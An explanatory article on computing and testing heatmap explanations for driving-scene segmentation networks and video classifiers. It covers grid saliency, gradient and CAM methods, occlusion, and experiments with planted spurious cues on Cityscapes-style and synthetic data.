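# What driving segmentation networks and video classifiers rely on, as shown by pixel-level explanations

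## What is being explained when a network labels a pixel or a video?

A pixel-level explanation is a map that scores each pixel of a neural network's input by its importance for one prediction. It is commonly called a heatmap, and also a "saliency map" or "attribution map". Researchers compute heatmaps because a network can give the right answer for reasons that will lead to wrong answers later, and accuracy figures alone do not reveal this. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, argue that developers of driving systems need transparency to debug their models and regulators need it to audit and certify them.

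What needs explaining depends on the network's output. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, while a video classifier gives one label to a whole clip.

### A street scene, pixel by pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as a photograph taken through a car's windshield showing a road, parked cars, houses and a woman on a bicycle. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A pixel on the woman's jacket might get 0.70 for "rider", 0.25 for "person" and 0.05 spread across the other classes. The network labels the pixel "rider" because that class has the highest probability. Each pixel has its own probabilities, and nothing forces neighboring pixels to agree, so networks sometimes label a cyclist's legs as one class and her shoulders as another.

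The standard measure of quality is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class, count the pixels that the network labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it gave to the class by mistake (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it missed (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Suppose riders cover 120 pixels, and the network labels 100 pixels as rider, 80 of them correctly. The IoU is 80 / (80 + 20 + 40), or 57%. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

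In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced a standard collection of such scenes, recorded from a moving car in 50 mostly German cities over spring, summer and autumn. Annotators drew fine outlines for 5,000 images from 27 of the cities, taking more than an hour and a half per image including quality control. They drew coarse outlines for another 20,000 images from the other 23 cities, taking under seven minutes per image. The benchmark scores 19 of the 30 classes and leaves out the rarest. The finely outlined images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one split. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

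The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, and the dataset's *Dataset Overview* lists the conditions as daytime with good or medium weather. A feature that reliably accompanies a class in Cityscapes therefore does so in daylight and mostly on German streets. The dataset can't show whether it still does at night or in a snowstorm.

A predictor can score well on road without using the image it is labeling. As a control, Cordts and colleagues assigned each pixel position the class most frequent there in the training images, and used this one map as the prediction for every test image. The map reached an IoU of 80.0% on road but zero on rider, person and bicycle, and its mIoU was about 10%. Road presumably scored well because it is nearly always at the bottom of the frame. A high score on road is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what a road surface looks like.

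### A video, from short pieces

A video classifier typically names the action or sport in a video. Whole videos are too large to train on conveniently, so engineers cut them into short runs of frames, called snippets, and use each snippet as a separate input.

In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) built C3D, a much-studied video classifier, from filters that extend over time as well as height and width, so that it can pick up motion. They trained it on Sports-1M, a set of 1.1 million sports videos in 487 categories. They took five random two-second clips from each training video and cropped inputs of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, from those clips. They labelled each input with the category of its video. To classify a new video, they averaged the network's predictions over ten random clips. With this averaging, the network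 trained from scratch ranked the right sport first for 60.0% of videos, compared with 44.9% of single clips.

Training on small pieces of the input is faster because the network has fewer variables to process, so it can run through more iterations, as Anders, Montavon and colleagues explain in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (2018). They also note that this assumes the information behind the label is local and present in each piece, which is often not the case. *SCSampler* (2019), which proposes a way to select informative clips, likewise notes that in long videos the target action is unlikely to appear in every clip. A snippet from a gymnastics video may show only the opening titles but still be labelled "tumbling" for training. Training then favours whatever in those frames happens to correlate with the label.

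Anders and colleagues call such a piece a "patch", a word with two unrelated meanings in this field. They mean a small part cut from a larger signal, which is all the network receives. Some segmentation networks also receive their input in patches of this kind. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) work with a network that slides a window across a CT scan, segments one window at a time and fuses the overlapping results.

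The other meaning comes from transformers, the architecture behind language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square tiles, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, turned each tile into a vector, and fed the sequence to a transformer as though the tiles were words. An image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 tiles of that size. The network receives all the tiles together and can relate any tile to any other. It therefore still has the whole image, whereas a network given a snippet of a video doesn't receive the rest of the video, so "tile" and "snippet" are safer words for the two cases.

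### Context, and when it misleads

Context means everything in the image outside the object being labelled. For the woman on the bicycle, that includes the bicycle, because Cityscapes gives bicycles a separate class.

A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but doesn't make that label correct. Relying on it works only while that correlation holds. Context can be part of what makes a label correct, so a well-behaved network should sometimes look beyond the object. The labelling rules of Cityscapes show why. Cordts and colleagues define a rider as a human who relies on some device for movement, including people on horses, on Segways and in wheelchairs. They define a person as a human who would primarily rely on their legs, including people pushing a bicycle or standing next to one with both legs on the same side of it.

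A bicycle underneath a human is excellent evidence for the label "rider", and comes close to being what the word means. If a woman riding a bicycle gets off and pushes it, she is probably still touching it, but the right label changes to "person". A network that has learned the rule "human in contact with a bicycle" gets the first scene right and the second one wrong, while one that has learned something about legs on either side of a frame may get both right. Whether the bicycle is a spurious cue depends on the rule the network has attached to it, so nobody can list good and bad context objects in advance.

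Riders are hard for segmentation networks in any case. In another control experiment, Cordts and colleagues took the true outline of every object and used a trained network only to choose its class. The IoU was 90.6% for person and 69.2% for rider. These results, from a 2016 network, show that a network can misclassify an object even when the outline is perfect, but they do not show that context caused the errors.

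*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labelled a cow as a horse because of its surroundings. The heatmap marked parts of the surroundings as responsible, and when the researchers removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. They attributed the error to the training data, in which horses are more likely than cows to stand on a road.

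### Three ways to compute a heatmap

Gradient methods use a derivative to calculate how strongly the score of a class would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and they mark the pixels where the response is largest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy, and that the popular variant Grad-CAM works on a coarser internal layer of the network instead, which makes its map blurrier.

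Perturbation methods change the image and run the network again. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an early version in which researchers covered one part of the image after another with a grey square and checked how this affected the predicted class. This needs no access to the network's inner workings, but it can take many runs.

The third family sends the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron passes to the layer below exactly as much as it received from the layer above, until every input pixel has a share of the score. This share is the pixel's relevance, and the shares add up to the original score, as Anders and colleagues explain when they apply the technique to video.

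A gradient measures how the score would change if the input changed slightly, whereas relevance divides the existing score among parts of the input. If a wheel is very strong evidence for a network's label, a slight change to the wheel may barely change the score. The gradient there will then be small, even though the wheel determined the label.

### Why a segmented image needs a request region

All three families need a number to start from. With a classifier this is easy, because the network gives one score per class: choose the class, and there is the number. (For a video one must also choose the snippet.)

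A segmentation network produces no such number. Cityscapes images have about two megapixels, so with 19 classes the network produces some 38 million scores per image at full resolution. One could add up the scores of a class over the entire image. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) discusses this shortcut and its drawback, which is that it explains the class as a whole. A map of what mattered for all the riders in a street does not isolate what mattered for the one at the kerb. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), which studies scans of blood vessels, therefore starts by selecting the output points it will explain.

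The request region is the set of output pixels whose predicted class is to be explained. The heatmap is a map of the input. The two are easy to confuse because the output and the heatmap usually have the same size and are laid over the same photograph, but the heatmap may mark pixels well outside the request region, which are called context.

An example from Hoyer and colleagues shows why it is useful to specify a request region. In one Cityscapes image, their network labelled a rider's legs correctly but labelled the upper body "person". They computed a separate heatmap for each part and found that the bicycle was important for the label on the legs but not for the one on the upper body. A single map for the whole image would have hidden this difference, which is the most informative thing about the error.

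Once the region is chosen, its many scores still have to be combined into one number. Brioso and colleagues compare four ways of doing this. One rewards support for pixels that belong to the original prediction, while another is meant to show what drives false positives. Two people who combine the scores differently can therefore apply the same method to the same region of the same image and get different heatmaps, without either making an error.

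### Looking right and being right

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the network used, whether or not the result looks plausible to a person. For example, a heatmap for "rider" that highlights the bicycle looks plausible because a person would also point to the bicycle, but that agreement doesn't show that the network used it.

Someone looking for spurious cues needs a heatmap that shows what the network relied on, even if the map looks wrong. If a network labels a cow as a horse because of the road, a faithful heatmap has to mark the road. A method that reliably produced attractive maps centred on the animal would hide this fault.

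The two qualities can also conflict in measurements. Brioso and colleagues divided CT scans into units in several ways, then tested the resulting maps by removing units in order of their supposed importance and tracking how the output changed. Regular blocks that ignored anatomy often did best on this test, while units that followed the organs gave maps that were easier to interpret clinically. The study used only eight test scans, so its evidence is limited, but it suggests that a heatmap should not be judged by how readily it makes sense.

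*CE-FAM* (2025), which proposes concept-based explanations, criticizes saliency maps for only highlighting regions and leaving users to interpret them. Even if a heatmap is faithful, a bright area over a bicycle is equally consistent with a network that has learned what riding is and one that has learned only that riders touch bicycles. Telling these apart requires an image of someone pushing a bicycle, since that person touches it without riding it.

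## How is a heatmap computed for one region of a segmented scene?

The cow and rider heatmaps described above come from grid saliency, a perturbation method by Hoyer and colleagues. It searches for the covering that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the network's label, rather than covering one spot after another. The parts that must stay visible are the explanation.

### The smallest part of the image that keeps the score

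The idea comes from image classification. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) described two searches. The "deletion game" is a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and the "preservation game" is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score up when everything else is removed. Grid saliency applies the preservation game to a request region instead of a whole image.

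A mask M gives every pixel a value between 0 (hide it) and 1 (keep it). If x is the image and a is a filler, such as a flat grey, the masked image is

p(x, M) = M · x + (1 − M) · a

at each pixel. Let f(x) be the probabilities that the network gives to the class in question, one for each output pixel, and let R be the request region. Grid saliency looks for the mask with the lowest cost, where

cost(M) = λ · |M| + (1/|R|) · Σ over R of max( f(x) − f(p(x, M)), 0 ).

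Here |M| is the sum of the mask values, so the first term penalizes visible area. The second term is the average probability that the request region loses when the mask hides the rest of the image. The "max" sets this loss to zero wherever the masked image scores at least as high as the original, so raising the score above its original value brings no further benefit. Dividing by |R|, the number of pixels in the region, puts large and small objects on the same scale. The sparsity weight λ sets how much probability a unit of visible area must preserve to stay visible.

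The sum covers only the pixels in R, so the network can stop recognizing the sky and the parked cars without penalty, as long as the pixels in R keep their label. The chosen class can be incorrect. For example, to find out why the network labeled a rider's upper body "person", one places R on the upper body and uses the scores for "person".

There is no closed formula for the best mask, so a computer searches for it by gradient descent. It works out how the loss would change with each mask value, adjusts all the values slightly, and repeats. Hoyer and colleagues took 100 such steps on small synthetic images, starting with every value at 0.5, and 80 steps on Cityscapes. The search aims for the smallest mask but may not find it, because it can get stuck at a mask that is only better than similar ones. The final masks also tended to be somewhat too large, and the researchers could often trim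 them further without much harm to the score.

### Keeping the object and searching the surroundings

Someone looking for spurious cues mostly wants to know about the object's surroundings, so Hoyer and colleagues changed the masked image to always include the object. Pixels inside R keep their original values regardless of the mask, and pixels outside R follow the formula above. The cost function is otherwise the same. With an empty mask, the network receives the object on a blank background, and the goal is to find the least context that restores the probability to its original level.

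Sometimes the network needs no context at all. If it is just as confident about the object on a blank background, every visible patch of street adds to the penalty without raising that confidence, so the best mask is empty. Hoyer and colleagues count this as a valid result, meaning the object is enough by itself. They typically got it for large, clearly identifiable cars and pedestrians.

The request region R needs to be chosen carefully, because the search treats whatever lies outside it as context. If R covers only a rider's legs, the rest of her body counts as context, along with the bicycle.

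The context version never hides any of the object, so it can't show which part of the object mattered. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) lets the mask cover the object too. The method first keeps only the area that the network labelled as the object and hides everything else. If needed, it then widens the visible area a little at a time until the Dice score between the new segmentation and the old one reaches 0.9. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. A second search then prunes the visible region, both inside the object and around it.

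### Mask cells, filler and weight

If the search could set the mask's value at every pixel independently, it could change the network's output with faint patterns that people barely notice, without removing the evidence. In Fong and Vedaldi's deletion experiments, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky but left the pole it was meant to delete. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarged it to the size of the image. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during the search.

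Hoyer and colleagues used even coarser masks, with a grid of 4 by 4 cells for synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels and a grid of 16 by 32 cells for Cityscapes, where each cell covers 64 by 64 pixels of a full-size image. Instead of using a smoothness penalty, they reset every mask value of 0.2 or less to zero at each step, which made the maps much less noisy.

The filler is a problem because a pixel can only be replaced, not deleted, and the replacement can also affect the network's output. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a green filler, which may raise a network's score for "giraffe" because it resembles grass. Fong and Vedaldi compared flat colour, random noise and blur, and found that blur was the least likely to produce artefacts. However, Dabkowski and Gal point out that blur removes little from images that are already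 smooth, such as a seashore. Road and sky are also smooth, so blur would presumably hide them badly, while a flat grey might be mistaken for asphalt.

Hoyer and colleagues placed the isolated object on a flat-colour background. For each synthetic image, they tried five shades from black to white and kept the one on which the object best retained its score. This favours the object over its context, because only the part of the score that the object lost on all five backgrounds is attributed to the context.

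The sparsity weight was 0.05 for the synthetic images and 0.01 for Cityscapes. A higher weight gives a smaller map. Hoyer and colleagues chose these values partly by looking at the maps for a few images. This is a weakness because the method is supposed to reveal what people don't expect, although on the synthetic images the results changed only gradually when they varied the settings. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a method that doesn't need the weight. It finds the mask with the highest score for a fixed visible area, repeats this for other areas, and picks the smallest area that reaches a preset score. Someone still has to choose that score, but a minimum confidence is easier to interpret than a weight that trades area against probability.

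### When either of two cues is enough

An invented example shows what the context search can miss. A rider is surrounded by 16 context cells, and λ is 0.05. The network gives "rider" a probability of 0.9 with the full context and 0.4 with none. One cell contains the bicycle and three contain road. Restoring the bicycle cell alone brings the probability back to 0.9, and so does restoring all three road cells. Restoring only one or two road cells has no effect, and neither does restoring the other 12 cells.

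| Visible context | Rider score | Probability lost | Price of area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bicycle cell | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three road cells | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All 16 cells | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Keeping the bicycle incurs the smallest penalty, so the heatmap shows only the bicycle. Deleting the bicycle still leaves the score at 0.9, because the road is enough to maintain it. A developer who sees only the heatmap might conclude that the network recognises riders by their bicycles and wrongly expect it to lose confidence without one.

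The map is correct, since the bicycle is the smallest context that restores the score, but it carries no information about the road. That matters if the road is the spurious cue. The same network might label a pedestrian in the middle of the road as a rider, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the heatmap, because the image they examined also contained a bicycle, which restores the score with less context.

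The distinction at work here is between sufficient and necessary evidence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both for a set S of input features and a tolerance ε:

- S is sufficient if the score with only S visible is within ε of the score for the full input.
- S is necessary if the score with S hidden, and everything else visible, is within ε of the score with everything hidden.

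(The paper averages over random fillers, while the example uses only one.) Among the context cells, the bicycle is sufficient because it gives the full 0.9 by itself. It is not necessary, because the score stays at 0.9 when it is hidden. Lowering the score to 0.4, its value without context, requires hiding the bicycle and at least one road cell. Each of the three pairs of the bicycle and a road cell is therefore a necessary set in this sense, even though no single cell is necessary.

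The deletion game would find one of these pairs. If each hidden cell adds a penalty of 0.05 to the remaining score, the total is 0.90 with nothing hidden, 0.95 with the bicycle hidden, and 0.50 with the bicycle and one road cell hidden. The resulting map would show the bicycle and one road cell, but not that either of the other two road cells would have worked equally well.

Removing a set of cells destroys the score only if it breaks up every sufficient set, so the removed set must contain at least one cell from each. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves a general version of this overlap, provided the sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are added. The paper then proposes looking for a small set that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, by minimising a weighted average of the two gaps. With equal weights, the average in the example is 0.25 for the bicycle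 alone and zero for the bicycle with a road cell. If the search may pick two cells, it picks such a pair, so at least some of the road appears on the map.

Which of the two kinds of region is larger depends on how the network combines evidence. In a photograph of seals that Dabkowski and Gal examined, the smallest sufficient region was a fragment showing parts of one seal's face and whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident in "seal", even though a person would have struggled to recognise the animal. The smallest region whose removal prevented the classification was much larger. By contrast, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally gives sparser maps than preservation. Both results are plausible, because if any one of several cues is enough, all of them have to be removed before the score falls, whereas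 if a network needs many parts together, removing one is enough.

Redundant cues of this kind are not rare, at least in classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of a classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the images, ten squares or fewer were enough. In their widest search, 18% of the images had between two and four such sets with no square in common. The paper also reports an average of nearly two non-overlapping sets per image, which does not fit that breakdown, so it is safer to conclude only that a sizeable minority of images have more than one. Context in street scenes may well behave differently from objects in photographs.

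Single heatmaps can mislead people in such cases. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study with images that had several sufficient regions. Participants had to predict how a network would respond when part of the image was covered. Their accuracy was slightly lower with two standard kinds of heatmap than with no explanation. Diagrams that showed several sufficient regions, and what happened when part of one was missing, raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%.

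### Gradients of the regional score

As the single score for their gradient maps, Hoyer and colleagues took the average class probability in the request region:

S = (1/|R|) · Σ over R of f(x).

They then built three kinds of map from S. The plain gradient map takes the derivative of S with respect to each pixel, drops the sign, and adds up the colour channels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 25 copies of the image with random noise added, so that fluctuations in opposite directions cancel. Integrated Gradients, in the form they used, averages the gradients of 25 dimmed copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to the original.

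The dimmed copies help where strong evidence, like the wheel mentioned earlier, has a small gradient. In the invented example, the plain gradient could be close to zero at both the bicycle and the road. The score may still be rising in a darker copy, so the gradient there can be larger at pixels where the plain gradient is near zero.

To get a context map, one computes the heatmap on the complete scene and then sets the values inside R to zero. The remaining values describe how sensitive the score is to each pixel when the rest of the scene is in place. Unlike the context version of grid saliency, they don't show whether the network would still give the object the same label with less context around it.

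Fong and Vedaldi raise a more basic objection to plain gradients. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, its gradient consists of those weights and is the same for every image. The map for a street with a bicycle would then be identical to the map for an empty street. The objection is weaker for deep networks because they are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi suspect that some of the problem remains and explains why gradient maps are often bright in irrelevant places. The maps also omit the gradient's sign, so a pixel that counts against "rider" can appear as bright as one that counts for it.

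### Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM

Inside a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the image a certain learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights these grids by their importance for a class and adds them up. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted it to segmentation under the name Seg-Grad-CAM. The calculation has three steps:

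1. Add up the class scores of all pixels in R, before their conversion into probabilities. Call the sum Y.
2. For each feature map A_k, take the derivative of Y with respect to each of its N positions and average the results. This gives one weight per map, α_k = (1/N) · Σ ∂Y/∂A_k.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the products, and set negative values to zero.

The region R can be a single pixel, an object or the whole image. When R was the whole image and the class was "sky", one of the paper's Cityscapes heatmaps was brightest on a tree.

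The heatmap depends on which layer is used to compute it. Vinogradova and colleagues used a U-Net, which compresses the image to a small "bottleneck" and then expands it again. The first layers gave maps of edges, and maps from layers closer to the output increasingly resembled the segmentation itself. They found the bottleneck the most informative. Hasany and colleagues argue in the MiSuRe paper that choosing the bottleneck is hard to justify because, although it summarises the image, other layers also determine the output.

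The averaging in the second step causes a more serious problem because it discards location. Suppose a feature map responds to wheels and has just two positions, one on the rider's bicycle and the other on a bicycle parked at the far edge of the image. Both have an activation of 4. The rider's score depends only on the first, so its derivative is 1 there and 0 at the second. Averaging the derivatives gives a weight of 0.5, so both positions get a value of 2 in the heatmap, and the parked bicycle appears as important as the rider's.

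Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmap can extend beyond the selected pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence that pixel's label. The network could not have used anything highlighted outside this field to label the pixel.

*Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the value at each position by its own derivative before adding up the maps. In the example, the ridden bicycle then gets 4 and the parked one gets 0. The method also lets the user pool the derivatives over windows of a chosen size. A window of one position gives the elementwise method, which *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes separately as Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. A window as large as the feature map gives Seg-Grad-CAM again.

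When Hasany and colleagues hid everything that Seg-XRes-CAM's sharper maps had not marked, the network sometimes failed to reproduce its label, so the marked pixels were important but not always sufficient. Taking the maximum within each window, instead of the mean, kept more of the image and worked better. They showed this on only a few sample images, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Occlusion by grid cells

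The grey-square method needs little change for segmentation. The squares follow a fixed grid, and each cell's value is how much the mean class probability in the request region falls when a grey square covers that cell. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) uses a 14 by 14 grid on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell measures 16 by 16 pixels.

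In the invented scene, occlusion marks nothing in the context. If only the bicycle is missing, the road keeps the score at 0.9, and if only one road cell is missing, the bicycle does, so all 16 drops are zero. For the same network and image, grid saliency marks the bicycle, and the deletion game marks the bicycle and one road cell. None of the three methods has malfunctioned. Occlusion leaves the context blank because it measures only what each cell adds when all the others are present.

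Sakib and colleagues rescale every heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If all the drops are tiny, this will stretch meaningless differences into what look like hot spots, so the user may not see the blank map that might have prompted them to look further.

### Cost, resolution and access

The figures in this table are for the settings described above. A forward pass is one run of the network, and a backward pass computes the derivatives.

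| Method | Passes for one map | Resolution | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | 80 to 100 forward and backward | 4 × 4 or 16 × 32 cells | Derivatives at the input |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and backward | Single pixels, but noisy | Derivatives at the input |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 25 forward and backward | Single pixels | Derivatives at the input |
| Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM | 1 forward and backward | Grid of the chosen layer | Activations and derivatives of an inner layer |
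| Occlusion | 197 forward | 14 × 14 cells | Outputs only |

Mask optimisation works for any architecture, but its search follows derivatives, so running it requires access to the network itself, even though papers often call it a black-box method. An outside auditor who can only submit images and receive segmentations is limited to occlusion and related methods. One of these is RISE, which covers the image with random masks and combines them according to how well each preserves the segmentation. Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 masks per map when they compared RISE with Seg-XRes-CAM.

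Masks can be computed quickly. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict the mask for a classifier in one pass, and it handled more than a hundred small images per second. Training it took 250,000 images, and its own errors can end up in the explanation.

Methods in the Grad-CAM family are fast but depend on convolutional feature maps. The MiSuRe paper warns that these methods are not guaranteed to work on transformers, although Seg-XRes-CAM has produced plausible maps for one network whose first half is a transformer. In the benchmark by Sakib and colleagues, both CAM methods were also less faithful than occlusion, which is slower but was better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the score.

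Coarse cells are a particular problem in street scenes. Sakib and colleagues note that fixed grids can miss thin structures, and streets have many of these, such as poles and bicycle frames. The problem is worse for distant objects. On Cityscapes, a faraway cyclist, her bicycle and the asphalt around it can all fit into a single cell of the grid saliency mask, so the map cannot separate them. Hoyer and colleagues therefore excluded objects of fewer than 10,000 pixels from their main analysis.

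## Can a heatmap find a spurious cue that was planted on purpose?

In the invented rider example, we could tell what each heatmap left out only because the example listed the network's response to every combination of cells. Nobody has such a list for a real network. If a heatmap for "rider" marks the road in a Cityscapes photograph, either the network relies on the road or the heatmap method made an error, and inspecting the photograph can't show which.

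Researchers can test a heatmap by planting a cue. They build a training set in which an irrelevant feature accompanies one class, train a network on it, and check whether the heatmap marks that feature. A limitation of this test is that the network may ignore the planted cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which exists in the data, from a shortcut, which appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

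A fair test therefore needs proof, independent of the heatmap, that the network uses the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) inserts the planted patch into photographs of ships and counts how many the classifier then labels as dogs. It separately measures how much of the strongest 10% of the heatmap falls inside the patch. Without the ship test, a heatmap that didn't highlight the patch might still be faithful, because the network might never have used the patch.

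### Digits on tied textures

Hoyer and colleagues built such a test for segmentation. Each image is grey-scale, 64 by 64 pixels, and contains one handwritten digit filled with a texture. The upper and lower halves of the background each have their own texture, and all the textures come from a pool of 25. The network trains on 50,000 images to label every pixel as one of the ten digits or as background.

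In the unbiased data, every texture is equally likely with every digit. In the biased versions, one digit (say, 2) always has a particular texture behind it, in the upper or lower half at random. The tie between digit and texture is strong if no other digit has that texture, and weak if the other digits have it as often as any other texture.

Even this "weak" cue is more informative than most features of a street. If the ten digits are equally common and each half of the background is drawn evenly from the pool, the texture appears in about 8% of the images of other digits. Seeing it then raises the chance of a 2 from 10% to nearly 60%, and not seeing it rules out a 2.

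Hoyer and colleagues made both versions for 50 pairs of digit and texture. To check that the networks had learned to rely on the texture, they tested them on unbiased images. The IoU of the tied digit fell clearly, and it fell further for the strong tie than for the weak one. The networks also got worse at segmenting digits that resembled the tied one. For example, tying a texture to 9 made the network worse at segmenting 4, probably because it now mistook a 4 on that texture for a 9.

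### Two scores for the map

The benchmark scores a heatmap M in two ways. Let C be all the pixels outside the digit, and B the part of C that has the tied texture. Then

detection = (sum of M over C) / (number of pixels in C)

localisation = (sum of M over B) / (sum of M over C).

Suppose the digit covers 1,000 of the 4,096 pixels, leaving 3,096 for C. If a map fully marks 800 pixels in C, 760 of them on the tied texture, its detection score is 0.26 and its localisation score is 0.95.

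A map that places its marks at random would score about 0.5 for localisation, because the texture fills half the background. Detection has no such baseline, so a score of 0.26 has to be compared with the scores of digits without a planted cue, for which the map of the surroundings should be nearly empty.

Grid saliency did well at both detection and localisation. Its detection scores clearly separated the tied digit from the other nine, for both weak and strong ties, and its localisation scores were above 0.9. These results used only biased images, which matters because a developer with an unbiased test set could measure the drop in IoU without a heatmap.

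The gradient variants stayed near 0.5 on localisation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were also unreliable at detection because their scores varied with the texture, and for some textures the maps concentrated on the wrong half. Integrated Gradients detected the tied digit about as well as grid saliency, but it also gave high scores to digits with no planted cue. A user would have to pick a threshold to separate real cues from false alarms, which is hard when the tie is weak.

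Some of those apparent false alarms may reflect a real dependence on the texture. In a dataset that strongly ties the texture to the digit 2, its absence is evidence against a 2 and so, indirectly, evidence for every other digit. The gradient maps drop the sign, so they would show this kind of dependence along with everything else. Grid saliency detects only context that supports the label, so it can't show context that counts against it. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that the damage to the 4 therefore never appeared in their maps.

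The result held for U-Nets with three different encoders, so it isn't specific to one network. It is still an easy test for the method, and the same people designed both. The planted texture fills half of the background, and the border between the halves coincides with a line of the 4 by 4 mask. Hoyer and colleagues averaged the gradient maps down to the same coarse grid, so resolution alone doesn't explain why those did worse. Passing this test shows that the search can find a large, regular cue, but it is little evidence about whether the search can find one the size of a bicycle wheel.

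### Right outline, wrong label

A fall in IoU doesn't show what kind of mistake the cue caused. Suppose a waterbird covers 1,000 pixels. One network traces it perfectly but labels half of it "landbird", and another misses half of it. The IoU for waterbird is 50% in both cases.

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, separated these mistakes. They computed no heatmaps, so their study measures the damage that a cue does and not how well an explanation reveals it. They sorted the pixels that truly belong to an object into three groups:

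- correct, if the network gives them the right object class;
- flipped, if it gives them the other object class;
- missed, if it labels them as background.

The three shares add up to one, and the flip rate is the flipped share.

They tied object class to scene in two datasets. The first contains cut-out birds pasted onto land or water, and the second contains ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors. A tie of 95% means that 95% of the training images of each class show it in its usual scene, while 50% means no tie. The test images contain all four combinations of class and scene in equal numbers, so half of them go against the tie.

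With a ResNet-50 encoder (a standard convolutional network) and the usual cross-entropy training, increasing the tie from 50% to 95% on the bird data raised the flip rate from 5.7% to 12.6%. Missed pixels rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The network still located the bird but more often misidentified its kind, sometimes for only part of the body.

Achara and colleagues also tried three remedies during training. One added a Dice term, which rewards overlap directly. Another, Group DRO, gives more weight to whichever combination of class and scene the network currently handles worst. The third, a variant of CutMix, altered only the backgrounds of the training images. The table gives the flip rates on the bird data, including those for MiT-B2, a transformer encoder.

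| Training | ResNet-50, no tie | ResNet-50, 95% tie | MiT-B2, no tie | MiT-B2, 95% tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.7% | 12.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| With Dice term | 5.3% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Group DRO | 5.4% | 11.7% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Background CutMix | 5.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 10.0% |

The remedies recovered about one percentage point with ResNet-50 and nothing with MiT-B2. Training on balanced data did far more than any of them.

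The effect was weaker and less regular in real photographs of cats and dogs than on pasted birds. As the tie got stronger, flips rose from 8.4% to 11.6% with ResNet-50 and cross-entropy, but only from 2.5% to 3.3% with MiT-B2, and they fell in two of the eight combinations of encoder and training. These are averages over all test images, so they can hide a rise among the images that go against the tie. The small differences are also hard to judge because the tables give no spread across repeated training runs.

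### Removing the background does not undo the harm

To find out where the flips came from, Achara and colleagues used the true outlines to mask the test images. They either kept the animal and painted the background an average colour, or kept the background and painted over the animal. They compared networks trained with a 95% tie to networks trained without one.

The strong tie raised flips most when only the background remained, as expected of networks that infer the class from the scene. Flips also increased, though by less, when only the animal remained, even though those images contained no misleading scene. This increase was clearest for the birds. A likely reason is that a network that can rely on the scene for 95% of its training images learns less about the birds themselves.

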